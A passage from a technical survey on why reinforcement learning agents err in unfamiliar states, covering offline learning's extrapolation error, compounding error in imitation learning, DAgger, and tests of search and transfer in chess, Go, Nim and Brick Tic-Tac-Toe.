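The alternative, LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP), trains four policies together. Each learns from its own random selection of the training levels, and a penalty discourages large differences from the group. In the test, LEEP takes the highest probability that any of the four policies gives to each move, then rescales these numbers to add up to 1. If one policy gives left 0.9 and right 0.1, while another gives left 0.2 and right 0.8, the combined probabilities are 0.53 and 0.47. The agent therefore chooses almost at random when its policies disagree like this, but usually makes the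 favoured move when they agree on one.

On average over five seeds, LEEP did clearly better than PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about equally well on BigFish. With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO's score on new levels fell during training and ended below that of its initial random policy. LEEP avoided this decline.

A score below random play fits Ghosh's explanation, because a random player doesn't keep repeating the same wrong move. But the experiment measured reward rather than repeated moves, so it doesn't show how many failures were loops. Some of LEEP's advantage comes from having several policies, because four policies trained without the penalty beat PPO in Maze, though they did worse than LEEP. Averaging the policies instead of taking the highest probability also did worse.

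*Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023) supports the same idea with a different method. Agents that explored during testing achieved the best results at the time on new levels of Maze, Heist and Jumper. Exploring helps less in a game where one error decides the result. In tic-tac-toe, for example, an agent that replies to a corner opening with another corner can't undo the mistake.

### Tests that tell the causes apart

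The causes predict different results when researchers change one part of the training at a time.

| Test | Result | Cause it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Play more games from rare states, but keep their total weight in training the same | Errors fall | Too few trials |
| Give rare states more weight without playing new games | Errors fall | Weak incentive |
| Test earlier versions of the agent, then retrain the latest one on stored old states | An earlier version did better, and retraining restores the skill | Forgetting |
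| Train several seeds on the same games | They agree in familiar states but not in unfamiliar ones | Several rules fit |

Visiting a state more often usually also increases its weight in training, unless each visit counts for less. In the relay tests, restarting the Humanoid from old states changed both, so we can't tell whether the restarts worked mainly because of the new trials or the extra weight. Keeping all past experience without restarts helped far less, so losing old data was probably not the main problem in those tests.

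Reweighting experience doesn't add information. If an agent has tried the 60% and 40% moves only twice each, it will choose the worse one 35% of the time, even if training repeats those four results a thousand times. But prioritised replay helped with rare objects in the simulated playroom, so part of that agent's problem was probably that it seldom trained on useful experience it already had.

To check for forgetting, researchers can save copies of the agent throughout training and use an oracle to test each copy on the same set of states that the agent eventually stopped visiting. If accuracy rises while the agent visits those states and falls after it stops, too few trials can't fully explain the errors. Researchers can then retrain the network on stored examples to see whether it regains the skill without losing another. Those examples should include the moves leading up to a mistake,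 because replaying only the catastrophes didn't help in experiments by Lipton and colleagues.

Comparing seeds is most useful when every agent learns from the same games. Agents that play their own games see different results by chance, so they can disagree even if only one rule fits. When the games are shared, an unlucky run of results tends to push every agent towards the same wrong move. If several rules fit, each agent may settle on a different move. If all the agents make mistakes even in their most familiar position, as the standard Chomp agents did, the rule itself may be hard for the network to learn, as parity is in Nim.

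## Why does learning from a fixed record of games add further errors?

The causes described so far can all affect an agent that keeps playing new games. An agent that learns offline, from a fixed record of games, also makes errors that new games would have corrected. It may overrate moves that nobody in the record tried. If one of its own moves leads to a position that isn't in the record, it has no example of how to continue.

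### Overrated moves

Many agents learn values with a method called Q-learning. Q(s, m) is the agent's estimate of the result it can expect after making move m in state s. Each entry in the record contains a state s, the move m that the player made, the reward r, and the next state s′ in which the same player had to move. For each entry, the agent adjusts its estimate:

Q(s, m) ← (1 − η) Q(s, m) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, m′)], with the maximum over all legal moves m′ in s′.

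The step size η, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate shifts towards the figure in square brackets. The discount γ reduces the weight of later rewards and can be 1 in a short game. In most board games, r is zero until the last move, so the estimate for m depends entirely on the agent's estimates for the next position.

The record supplies the state s, the move m, the reward r and the next state s′, but the agent itself searches for the best next move m′ among all legal moves, including those that nobody in the record made in s′. The network extrapolates a value for these moves from whatever similar examples it has seen. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the resulting mistake extrapolation error.

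These mistakes don't cancel out, because taking the maximum favours overestimates. Suppose s′ has seven legal moves that all lead to a draw, so each has a true value of 0. If the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, each is right on average, but the highest of the seven averages 0.135. The update then passes this excess back to the move that led to s′. If every move one turn earlier leads to a similar position, and each move's estimate has a new error of the same size, the highest estimate there is too high by at least 0.27 on average. After five such turns the excess is at least 0.68, so a drawn position looks like a probable win.

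Now suppose the record contains only one of the seven moves, and the agent's estimate for it is exactly right. The agent chooses an unrecorded move unless it underrates all six, which has a probability of 1/64. It therefore chooses an unrecorded move in 98% of such positions. This does no harm when every move draws, but a network's errors about unseen moves can be far larger than 0.1, and then a losing move may look best.

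An agent that is still playing lowers its estimate of an overrated move when it makes the move and loses. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that overestimates can even help such an agent by leading it to try moves it knows little about. An agent learning from a fixed record can't try the move, so it never gets a result that would correct the estimate, and more training only spreads the error to more states.

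### Two agents with the same data

Fujimoto and colleagues tested this with Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot from the relay tests. They used DDPG, a learning method in which one network estimates the values of actions and another learns to choose the actions with the highest estimated values. One agent produced the record, and a new agent learned from it without controlling the robot.

The experiments used three kinds of record. The first contained a million steps from an agent's whole training, with a lot of random noise added to its actions to vary the examples widely. The second contained a million steps by a fully trained expert. The third was a growing record from which two agents learned at the same time, though only one of them chose the actions.

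In all three tests, the agent that only watched did much worse than the agent that acted. When trained on the expert's record, the watching agent soon learned to take actions that the expert never took, because it overestimated their value. Its value estimates were unstable or kept growing.

The third test is the most informative because both agents used the same learning method and data. The watching agent still did much worse in every trial. The acting agent's one advantage was that the data included the results of its own choices.

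The problem occurs in games with a short list of moves as well as in robots, whose actions vary continuously and so mostly can't appear in any record. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports that on records from several Atari video games, the standard methods did worse than both the recorded player and a deep Q-network that could play for itself.

### Staying close to the record

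In the simplest repair, the agent's update takes the maximum only over moves m′ that the record contains for s′. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that if the agent stores its values in a table and each move always has the same consequence, this version does at least as well as the recorded player from any state in the record.

An agent that learns from a fixed record of games can do better than any single game in it. Suppose one game has a good opening and a poor ending, another has a poor opening and a good ending, and both pass through the same position. The agent can play the first game up to that position and then continue with the second. In a two-player game, though, this is guaranteed to work only if the opponent always replies to a position in the same way. Otherwise, a few lucky replies in the record can make a bad move look good.

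Exactly the same state rarely occurs twice, so Fujimoto and colleagues built an approximate version called BCQ (batch-constrained deep Q-learning). One network generates actions like those in the record, and another adjusts them slightly. Two more networks estimate the value of each action, and BCQ gives more weight to the lower estimate. In the Hopper tests and others like them, BCQ matched or beat the recorded player every time. It also did much better than a noisy expert that had acted at random 30% of the time. When the record came from a good expert, however, simply copying the recorded actions did best.

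Another fix is to make the estimates for unrecorded moves pessimistic. If the agent in the seven-move example subtracts 0.2 from each of these estimates, the chance that at least one unrecorded move still looks better than the recorded move falls from 98% to 13%. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) still presents keeping the policy near the record and lowering the values of unsupported moves as the common strategies.

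Implicit Q-learning (IQL) does not estimate the values of unseen moves during value learning. It fits each state's value to the values of recorded moves only, but penalises underestimates more than overestimates. If a state has two equally common recorded moves worth 0 and 1, an ordinary average gives 0.5. If underestimates count nine times as much as overestimates, the best fit is 0.9, close to the value of the better move.

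All these repairs make it harder for the agent to improve on weak play. For example, a penalty of 0.2 on unrecorded moves makes the agent reject one that is better than the recorded move by 0.1. *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that methods biased towards the record struggle in regions where the recorded play is poor. Newer methods try to reduce this problem. In *Drift Q-Learning*, Houssaini, Danesh and colleagues (2026) report that their method, which pulls actions towards the record while keeping them varied, lost little performance when they degraded the data.

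*A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of offline learning, explains that one policy's results generally can't be used to predict another's. If the record doesn't contain the moves that lead to a high reward, no algorithm can learn from the record that those moves lead to one.

### Drifting away from the recorded games

An agent that only copies recorded moves doesn't estimate values, so it can't overestimate them. This method, called behaviour cloning, trains the agent to predict the expert's move in each recorded position. But the agent's own moves determine which positions it reaches next, and those may differ from the ones it trained on.

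Suppose the agent makes 40 moves in a game and has a 1% chance of departing from the expert's choice on each. The chance of at least one departure is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%. Some departures aren't unforced errors, because a position can have several best moves, but even these can lead to a position that the record doesn't contain.

The number of departures then depends on how well the agent copes with new positions. If it still departs on 1% of moves in those positions, it makes 40 × 0.01 = 0.4 departures per game on average. If it gets every move wrong after the first departure, move t is right only when the first t moves are all right, which has probability 0.99^t. The expected number of departures is then the sum of 1 − 0.99^t over the 40 moves, or about 7.2.

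The total can be higher still if the departures come early. Write T for the number of moves and ε for the average rate of departure in the expert's own games. The rates at the separate moves then add up to Tε. A first departure can spoil at most T moves, so

expected wrong moves ≤ T × Tε = T²ε.

With 40 moves and a 1% error rate, the limit is an average of 16 mistakes per game. An agent reaches it if it departs from the expert's path on the first move in 40% of games and gets all 40 moves wrong in those games, but follows the expert throughout the rest. Its error rate, averaged over the expert's 40 positions, is still 1%.

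| What happens after a departure | Expected wrong moves in a game |
|---|---|
| The agent keeps its 1% rate | 0.4 |
| Every move is wrong; the first departure can come at any point | 7.2 |
| Every move is wrong; the first departure always comes on move 1 | 16 |

Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved this quadratic limit in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Doubling the length of the game can quadruple the points lost. The limit matters most in games that give a reward at every step. In a board game that counts only a win, draw or loss, a departure can't lose the agent more than 2 points, however many bad moves follow it. With a 33% chance of departing, the agent loses at most 0.66 points per game on average.

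### Asking an expert about the new positions

A limit proportional to T, rather than T², is possible if the agent is accurate in the positions it reaches itself. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, derive it by imagining a game in which the agent makes the first k moves and the expert finishes. They raise k one move at a time, from 0 to T. Each increase gives the agent one more decision. If it departs from the expert there, the cost is at most some amount u, because the expert takes over straight afterwards. Adding up the T increases gives

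extra cost ≤ u × T × ε′,

where ε′ is the agent's rate of departure in its own games. If the expert can recover quickly from any mistake, u is small. With u = 1 and ε′ = 0.01, the limit for 40 moves is 0.4.

A record of the expert's games can't reveal ε′, because it contains the wrong positions. Ross and colleagues therefore proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation), which works as follows:

1. Train the agent to copy a set of expert games.
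2. Let the agent play, and record every position it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right move in each of those positions.
4. Add the answers to the earlier data, retrain the agent on everything, and return to step 2.

The expert only has to label the positions, not play them out. In some versions, the expert also makes some of the moves in early rounds, when the agent is still weak and might otherwise collect many positions it will never reach again.

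Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a racing game with a track that floats in space. A person demonstrated the steering, and a simple linear controller learned to copy it from small images. With ordinary copying, more laps brought no improvement, because the person's laps were all very similar and contained almost no examples of how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, each round used one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images, and after 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off the track.

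In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could simulate the game exactly, and it always jumped well before an obstacle. The copying agent sometimes got stuck against an obstacle because it had no examples of how to jump from that position. With DAgger, the agent eventually learned to get unstuck, because the expert supplied the correct move for the positions where the agent got stuck. The agent did slightly better when the expert made some of the early moves, averaging about 3,030 units of distance per stage instead of 2,980, possibly because the expert's moves freed Mario and led to more varied examples.

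In a solved game, an oracle can replace the expert, much as one did for the AZAL agents of Kong and colleagues. But the oracle labels only the positions the agent reaches, so errors can remain in other positions, as they did for AZAL on the larger Chomp board.

### A revised bound for copying

For more than a decade, the T² limit was a standard argument for asking an expert during training. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that copying alone can do much better than that limit.

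The older argument limits the errors per move and then multiplies by the length of the game. Foster and colleagues instead work with ρ, the probability that the copy departs from the expert anywhere in a whole game. Until the first departure, the two play identically. So ρ is the same whether the expert or the copy is choosing the moves, and the expert's own games are enough to estimate it. A game with no departure loses nothing, which gives

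average loss ≤ R × ρ,

where R is the range of possible total rewards.

They then prove that a common training method keeps ρ small. For each recorded move, the network's loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the expert's move. With n recorded games and N candidate policies, the average loss in reward is at most

8R × ln(2N/δ) / n

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The length of the game doesn't appear in this formula. With a million candidate policies, 14,000 recorded games and δ = 0.05, the limit is 1% of the reward range. (A real network can represent far more than a million policies, so this is only an illustration.) If each step can earn up to one point, R equals T, and the limit grows in proportion to the length of the game instead of its square.

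Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by copying trained agents in the Walker2d robot simulation and the Atari game BeamRider. They varied episode length and adjusted the scores to account for it. The copies' shortfall didn't depend on episode length in Walker2d, and it shrank slightly in longer episodes of BeamRider.

The bound holds only if the expert always makes the same move in the same state, the candidate policies include the expert's, and the agent uses the same network throughout the game. If the agent has a separate policy for each move number, the quadratic growth can return, and asking an expert can help. If the expert varies its moves, as human players do, quadratic growth is unavoidable in some tasks with a reward at every step, even if the agent can ask the expert.

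Under the stated conditions, no method of asking an expert can improve on the new bound for every possible task. This doesn't contradict DAgger's success in the racing game, where one of the conditions fails because a linear controller probably can't reproduce a person's steering exactly. Foster and colleagues say that asking an expert probably has practical advantages that the theory's usual assumptions are too coarse to explain.

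The bound also guarantees only that a well-trained copy will seldom leave the expert's path, not that it will play well in unfamiliar states. A copy that met the bound could still lose every game in which an opponent forced it off that path.

### Wrong values or new states?

Researchers have usually blamed poor offline results on inaccurate value estimates. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) considered two other explanations in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* The agent might derive a poor policy from good estimates, or its policy might fail in states it first encounters when it acts.

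Researchers trained the value estimates and the policy separately, using different amounts of data for each, in 15,488 runs across eight simulated tasks. The method of turning values into a policy often mattered more than the method of learning the values. One popular method copies recorded actions, giving more weight to those with higher estimated values. A more direct method pushes the policy towards actions with higher estimated values and penalises it for choosing actions that differ from the recorded ones. The direct method did as well or better in 15 of 16 comparisons. On one walking task, it scored 191 and the copying method scored 99, with both using the same method of value learning.

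Weighted copying has two weaknesses that help explain this. It can only blend actions already in the record. Its weights also grow exponentially, so a few examples can dominate the training. For example, an action with a weight of e^10 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a weight of e^2.

To test the third explanation, Park and colleagues measured how far the agent's actions were from those of a strong expert policy in three sets of states:

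- states from the training record
- states from the same source that they had kept out of training
- states that the agent reached when it acted

Park and colleagues trained agents offline on six tasks, then let them practise. In many of the tasks, practice reduced the error in the states that the agent reached itself but left the error in the other two sets of states unchanged. The error in the agent's own states was also the best predictor of its score. They conclude that current methods may already learn about as much as they can in states like those on record, and that errors in new states often limit the score.

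This comes close to measuring the gap directly, but with a weaker oracle. The expert policy only approximates the best one, and an action can differ from the expert's without being worse. Errors on recorded states may also have stayed flat because practice didn't target those states, rather than because the agent had nothing left to learn there.

If the conclusion is right, the usual fixes solve only part of the problem. Pessimism discourages unseen moves in familiar states, but it doesn't help the agent choose a move in an unfamiliar one. Park and colleagues found that a record with more varied states generally produced better agents, even when it contained worse actions. They also improved several agents without new training by adjusting each action slightly during the test to raise its estimated value. Since those estimates came from the old record, this suggests that the agents' value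 estimates were often more useful in new states than their policies were.

Later work agrees with only part of this account. *What Matters for Batch Online Reinforcement Learning in Robotics?* (2025) compared two ways of using value estimates in robots that alternate between collecting data and learning from it. Sampling several actions from a policy trained to copy the data and choosing the one with the highest estimate worked significantly better than training the policy on the estimates, the approach Park and colleagues recommend. The settings differ, though, because in the robot study each new batch of data changes the range of actions the policy must fit.

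*Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on Park and colleagues' work by training one network only to propose actions like those in the record and using a separate value network to choose among them at test time. An error in the values can still lead to a bad choice, but it can't distort the network that proposes actions. *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (2026) describes value learning as a key bottleneck in long and complex tasks. In one of Park and colleagues' own tests, a large maze with a reward only at the goal, the choice of value-learning method mattered more than the method used to turn values into a policy.

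### Starting outside the record

*RAD* (2026) tests offline agents by starting them in states that their training record doesn't cover, and proposes a remedy. An agent in a new state looks up similar states in the record, finds a high-scoring state that followed one of them, and plans a route to it. The agent can then continue as the recorded player did.

In one test, agents learned from the experience of a partly trained agent and then started from states reached by an agent that acted at random. The table gives their scores from ordinary starting states and from these new ones, on a scale where an expert scores about 100. HalfCheetah is a two-legged running robot.

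| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL (pessimistic values) | 45.5 → 37.9 | 95.0 → 63.6 | 77.2 → 50.6 |
| Decision Transformer (predicts actions from a target score) | 36.6 → 26.3 | 82.7 → 35.7 | 66.6 → 46.0 |
| MOPO (learns a simulator) | 53.1 → 62.3 | 67.5 → 39.5 | 39.0 → 78.6 |
| DiffStitch (adds invented routes to the record) | 44.7 → 26.4 | 102.1 → 37.6 | 86.6 → 13.7 |
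| DiffuserLite (generates plans) | 41.6 → 37.6 | 96.6 → 60.4 | 90.2 → 73.9 |
| DL-RAD (DiffuserLite with look-up) | 44.4 → 39.2 | 100.4 → 90.2 | 93.5 → 85.8 |

Five of the six methods did worse on every robot. On average, DiffuserLite lost about 25% of its score and DL-RAD about 10%, so the look-up seems to help. The sixth method, MOPO, scored higher on two robots, and its Walker2d score doubled. The new starting states are very unlikely to explain the doubling, because every other method did worse on Walker2d. The two sets of MOPO results may come from runs that differed in other ways. The comparison also lacks a benchmark agent trained from the new states, which would show how much reward was available there.

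The other test used a four-legged robot in a maze. The researchers removed every recorded route that entered the bottom right region, trained the agents on the rest, and started them inside that region. DL-RAD's score fell from 86.7 in the ordinary test to 36.7 on the medium-sized maze, and from 80.0 to 0 on the large one. With a fifth of the region's data restored, it scored 52.2 on the medium-sized maze and 47.8 on the large one.

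Four other methods scored zero in all these conditions. Decision Transformer and MOPO had also scored zero in the ordinary version of both mazes, so their results mean little here. The drop is more striking for DiffuserLite, which had scored 78 and 72 in the ordinary mazes, and for CQL, which had scored 65.8 and 20.8. When a fifth of the data was restored, DL-RAD recovered but DiffuserLite still scored zero.

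Looking up similar states works well in a maze, where nearby places usually lead to the same route. It would be riskier in a board game, where a position that differs by one piece may need a different move.

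## When does play hold up in states the agent has not seen?

An agent can play well in a state it never trained on if the state works like familiar ones and the agent treats it like them. It can also find a good move by searching ahead during the game. Or the position may have so many good moves that the agent can guess and still do well. In that case, the agent can look robust even if it has learned nothing that applies there.

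### Treating different states as the same

In tic-tac-toe, an agent that treats rotated boards as the same position has three openings to learn instead of nine. If it has practised against one corner opening, it can answer the other three, even if they never occurred in training.

Researchers call this kind of grouping a state abstraction, and each group is an abstract state. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) studies when a grouping lets an agent carry a skill over to larger tasks. Its main example is the children's game of hot and cold. The agent looks for a goal on an endless grid without seeing its own position. After each move, it learns only whether it got closer ("warm") or farther away ("cold"). A few recent moves and signals are still enough to choose one of eight directions. An agent that groups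 its past experience by direction can use the same policy 50 steps from the goal as three steps away.

Their theorem limits how much reward such an agent can lose in a new task. It assumes that only the starting states differ between training and test, while the rules, rewards and observations stay the same. The agent has a limited set of observations and moves, uses one fixed grouping with finitely many abstract states, and has found the best policy for the grouped version of the training task. Then

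loss in test return ≤ (A + D) / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount on later rewards. A measures the error from grouping states that differ in their rewards or in what happens next. D measures how far the rewards and consequences of each abstract state differ between training and test. Both give more weight to states that the agent or a perfect player visits often in the test, so a crude grouping does little harm in states that neither of them reaches. The limit can be loose, because with γ = 0.99 it multiplies the errors by 100.

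Using more abstract states reduces A, but it also makes it more likely that the test will include some that the agent never met. Suppose the agent makes T observations in training, there are n abstract states, and every possible pattern of visits is equally likely in training and in the test. The expected share of test visits to abstract states missing from training is then

(n − 1) / (T + n − 1).

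After 1,000 observations, the share is 0.7% with eight abstract states and 50% with 1,000 abstract states. Visits in real games don't follow this assumption, so these figures only illustrate the trade-off.

In the hot-and-cold experiment, Mustakim and Lehnert grouped histories by their last few moves and signals, and built a table of the best moves for every history that could arise from a start within three steps of the goal. They then tested the table from 50 steps away, making a random move whenever a history was missing. Histories of one or two steps held too little information and led to many mistakes. Four steps worked much better. Longer histories led to more mistakes again because many that came up in the test were missing from the table. Too little practice can't explain these mistakes, since the table covered every possible training history.

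In a second experiment, a sign at the start of a corridor points left or right towards the goal. An agent that remembers only the sign reaches the goal from any distance. An agent that relies on its entire history does no better than chance in long corridors, because it has never seen a history that long.

Sometimes no learning method can succeed. If every training episode shows the sign for "right", the agent can't learn from experience what the sign for "left" means, so it can only guess or rely on an assumption its designers built in. The same is true if the training task has too little in common with the test. More data or computing power won't help, because the agent would only get better at the training task.

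Mustakim and Lehnert supplied the groupings themselves and left open how an agent could learn them. They suggest that limiting the number of abstract states may work better than enlarging the model, but neither experiment used a neural network. A large network could also have few abstract states, since it can treat many boards alike.

A game's simple structure helps an agent play well in unfamiliar states only if the agent learns that structure. In five-heap Nim, the nim-sum sorts all 3,840 positions into 16 groups, and the player to move is losing in only one group. The AlphaZero network that Zhou and Riis trained still chose wrong moves in many of these positions.

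### Chess with unusual boards

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested a much larger network, a transformer with 270 million parameters. It learned offline by copying the moves that Stockfish chose in about 525 million positions. It doesn't search ahead, and nothing prevents it from choosing an illegal move.

The researchers removed positions from the training data if they had more pieces of one type than a player starts with, such as three white queens, or if a player had two bishops on squares of the same colour. Both kinds of position can occur in real games after pawn promotion. They also tested the network on shuffled starting positions, including those of Chess960, a chess variant that rearranges the back row. The most extreme boards had two kings, two to four white rooks and up to 15 white knights.

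| Positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
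| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% | 22.8% | 84.6% |
| Many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The rules of movement transferred well to the unfamiliar puzzles. The network made only four illegal moves in them, each with a pinned piece (one that can't move without exposing its own king to attack). A bishop moves the same way on every board, so almost any training game gives practice with that rule.

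The network was less consistent at choosing good moves. Its best results came in the unfamiliar puzzles, where it matched Stockfish's move only 2.8 percentage points less often than in ordinary puzzles. With 1,000 puzzles in each set, that difference could be due to chance. Each puzzle normally has only one good move, so a match is stronger evidence of good play there than in other positions. The match rate was much lower in the other unfamiliar positions, but a move that differs from Stockfish's isn't necessarily an unforced error.

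Complete games give clearer evidence of a decline. Against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third of six in standard chess. It came fifth in Chess960, even though full-strength Stockfish had played the first ten moves for both sides. It came last in Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. The network had never trained for that goal, but it still won 76 of 250 games as Black and 31 of 250 as White.

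On the chess website Lichess, the network's ratings were nearly the same in standard chess (1550) and Chess960 (1571). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also rely on memorised openings and familiar patterns, while Stockfish searches the same way in both games. If so, the network kept its rating in Chess960 partly because its opponents also faced unfamiliar positions.

### How search corrects a wrong guess

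An agent that searches doesn't have to play the move its network likes best. In AlphaZero's form of Monte Carlo tree search, each simulation explores the move with the highest total of

Q(m) + c × P(m) × √N / (1 + n(m)).

Q(m) is the average value of the positions the search has reached after move m, and P(m) is the probability the network gives to m. N is the number of simulations, n(m) is how many of them tried m, and c is a constant. The second term is an exploration bonus that is larger for moves with a high probability and shrinks each time the search tries them. After the last simulation, the agent plays the move it has tried most often.

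*On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) gives an example from a chess endgame played by Leela Chess Zero. One queen move wins and another only draws. The network gave the drawing move a slightly higher probability, 10.7% against 9.7%, but it valued the position after the winning move at 0.35 and after the drawing move at 0.01. The search switched to the winning move after a few simulations because the network's values for the resulting positions were more accurate than its move probabilities.

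If the network gives the right move a very low probability, the search may take a long time to try it. Suppose there are two moves and the exploration constant c is 1. The network gives the winning move a low probability, and the search values it at 0 until trying it. The other move keeps an average value of 0.2. The search first tries the winning move after about 580 simulations if its probability is 1%, and after about 42,000 if it is 0.1%. If the probability is zero, the search never tries the move. Search failed in five-heap Nim because the network gave the right move a very low probability.

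### Leela against exact endgame tables

Haque, Wei and Müller tested Leela on chess endgames with three or four pieces, counting the kings. Tables of perfect play exist for all of these endgames, so they could check every move. They counted mistakes on the win–draw–loss scale. They compared an early version of the network with a strong one, both without search and with 400 simulations per move. The table shows their total results for the six four-piece endgames, which contain 20.6 million test positions.

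| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 2,061,880 (10.0%) | 171,936 (0.8%) |
| Strong | 47,581 (0.23%) | 714 (0.003%) |

Search removed about 92% of the early network's mistakes and 98% of the strong network's. So a better network makes fewer mistakes on its own and also makes search more effective. In the three-piece endgames, the strong network with search made no mistakes.

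In the queen-against-rook endgame, the only mistakes left after search were in positions where the outcome depended on a checkmate many moves away. Search works well in endgames with few pieces, as it does in late Connect Four positions.

Search can also replace a right move with a wrong one. In one position, the network's first choice was a winning pawn move, but its value estimates were slightly higher for a king move that only drew. Leela played the king move with up to 1,600 simulations and settled on the pawn move after about 2,700. In another position, both the network and the search started with the wrong move, and the search took about 12,000 simulations to correct it.

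Haque and colleagues didn't count how often these positions occurred in Leela's training games. The results therefore show that search can correct wrong guesses, but not how many of those guesses were wrong because the positions were unfamiliar.

Search may also fail to choose a winning move that it has tried many times. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, a conference talk by Haque, Husna and colleagues, describes tests of KataGo, a strong Go program, on endgames that divide into independent regions, which lets a specialised solver find the best moves. In one position, KataGo's network gave the only winning move a probability of 10%, and three losing moves 35%, 17% and 11%. A probability of 10% is high enough for the search to try the move often, but KataGo still hadn't chosen it after searching 200,000 positions. It estimated its chance of winning at 30% to 34%, although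 correct play wins every time. More search doesn't help much if the values it relies on don't distinguish winning positions from losing ones.

### A brick in the wrong place

*Brick Tic-Tac-Toe* (Tan and Motani, 2022) tests search on a game where the only change between training and test is the position of a brick that blocks one square. Two players try to get four in a row on a 7 × 7 board. If the board fills up before either does, the second player wins. With best play, the first player can win wherever the brick is.

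Tan and Motani trained an AlphaZero agent for two weeks with the brick in the centre, using 100 simulations per move. They then moved the brick one square diagonally. The agent's opponent looked two moves ahead and scored each position with a handwritten formula that counted possible lines of four. The opponent won every game in which it moved first, on both boards.

| First player against the formula-based opponent | Wins with the brick in the centre | Wins with the brick moved |
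|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, no search | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| AlphaZero, 100 simulations | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| AlphaZero, 1,000 simulations | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Tree search without a network, 1,000 simulations | 9 of 100 | 9 of 100 |
| Tree search without a network, 10,000 simulations | 51 of 100 | 51 of 100 |

The network had learned the game so well on the training board that it didn't need search there. On the test board, it didn't win a single game, even with ten times as much search as it had used in training. A search that used no network and judged positions by playing random moves to the end of the game did slightly better with the same number of simulations. The network may therefore have made the search worse on this board.

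More search helped on average. When Tan and Motani ran ten games with the brick on each of the 49 squares, the agent won 28% of games with 100 simulations and 74% with 1,000. The original test board was one of those where more search did not fix the agent's play, but an agent trained with the brick in either of two places won every game there.

The results on a single board are weaker evidence than 100 games would suggest. If the players repeat nearly the same moves in every game, 100 losses may be little more informative than one. Tree search without a network scored exactly the same on both boards in every pairing. Separate runs of a partly random method would be very unlikely to match so closely, so these scores are weak evidence that it plays equally well on both.

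The formula-based opponent gives clearer evidence of why some players cope with a moved brick. Its formula counts lines the same way everywhere on the board, so a new brick position doesn't require a new rule. The opponent also benefits from search.

### Positions where a poor guess costs nothing

An agent can make mistakes equally often in familiar and unfamiliar positions even if it knows nothing about the unfamiliar ones. Suppose each familiar position has ten legal moves, only one of them good, and the agent finds it 90% of the time. Each unfamiliar position also has ten legal moves, but nine of them are good. If the agent moves at random there, its error rate is 10% in both groups and the gap is zero. Subtracting a random player's gap, as described earlier, would reveal the problem, because a random player's error rate falls from 90% in the familiar positions to 10% in the unfamiliar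 ones.

The stable, four-legged Ant in the relay tests benefited from a forgiving task in this way.

A lenient score can have the same effect. In the Chess960 starting positions, the chess transformer's move was among Stockfish's top ten 88.8% of the time. But only pawns and knights can normally move at the start, which leaves at most 20 legal moves. Mészáros and colleagues note that neither Stockfish nor the network ever moved a pawn one square, so they chose from only 12 moves. A random choice from those 12 would be in the top ten 83% of the time, so the network did only slightly better than chance.

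The network matched Stockfish's first choice 22.7% of the time, well above the 8% expected from choosing at random among the 12 moves, so it applied some useful knowledge to these positions. But this measure is too strict, because several opening moves may be about equally good. Neither figure measures how often the network made an unforced error.

Haque, Wei and Müller partly avoided this problem by leaving out positions where every move led to the same result. Including them would have lowered the error rate without Leela playing any better. But their test still included positions where all but one of the moves were good, and they didn't report how often a random player would err.

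An agent can also have a low average error rate but make mistakes more often in a small group of positions. In queen-against-rook endgames, only 3.4% of the test positions are draws. The strong network without search made mistakes in 2% of those draws, but in only 0.15% of the wins. The drawn positions may have fewer good moves, or the network may have had less practice with them. The published results aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

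### Agents that trained without noise

Agents trained on the original game can sometimes play an altered version better than agents trained on that version. Bono, Madan and colleagues report this effect in small grid versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout in *The Indoor-Training Effect* (AAAI 2025). They named it by analogy with tennis, where a player might learn the basics faster indoors, away from the wind.

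Bono and colleagues added noise by slightly changing the probabilities of moving between states before each game. The game could then occasionally jump to a state that the normal rules wouldn't allow next. One group of agents trained without noise and another with it, and both played the noisy version in the test. The agents stored their values in tables and trained for 1,000 episodes. The researchers averaged the results over 500 agents of each kind.

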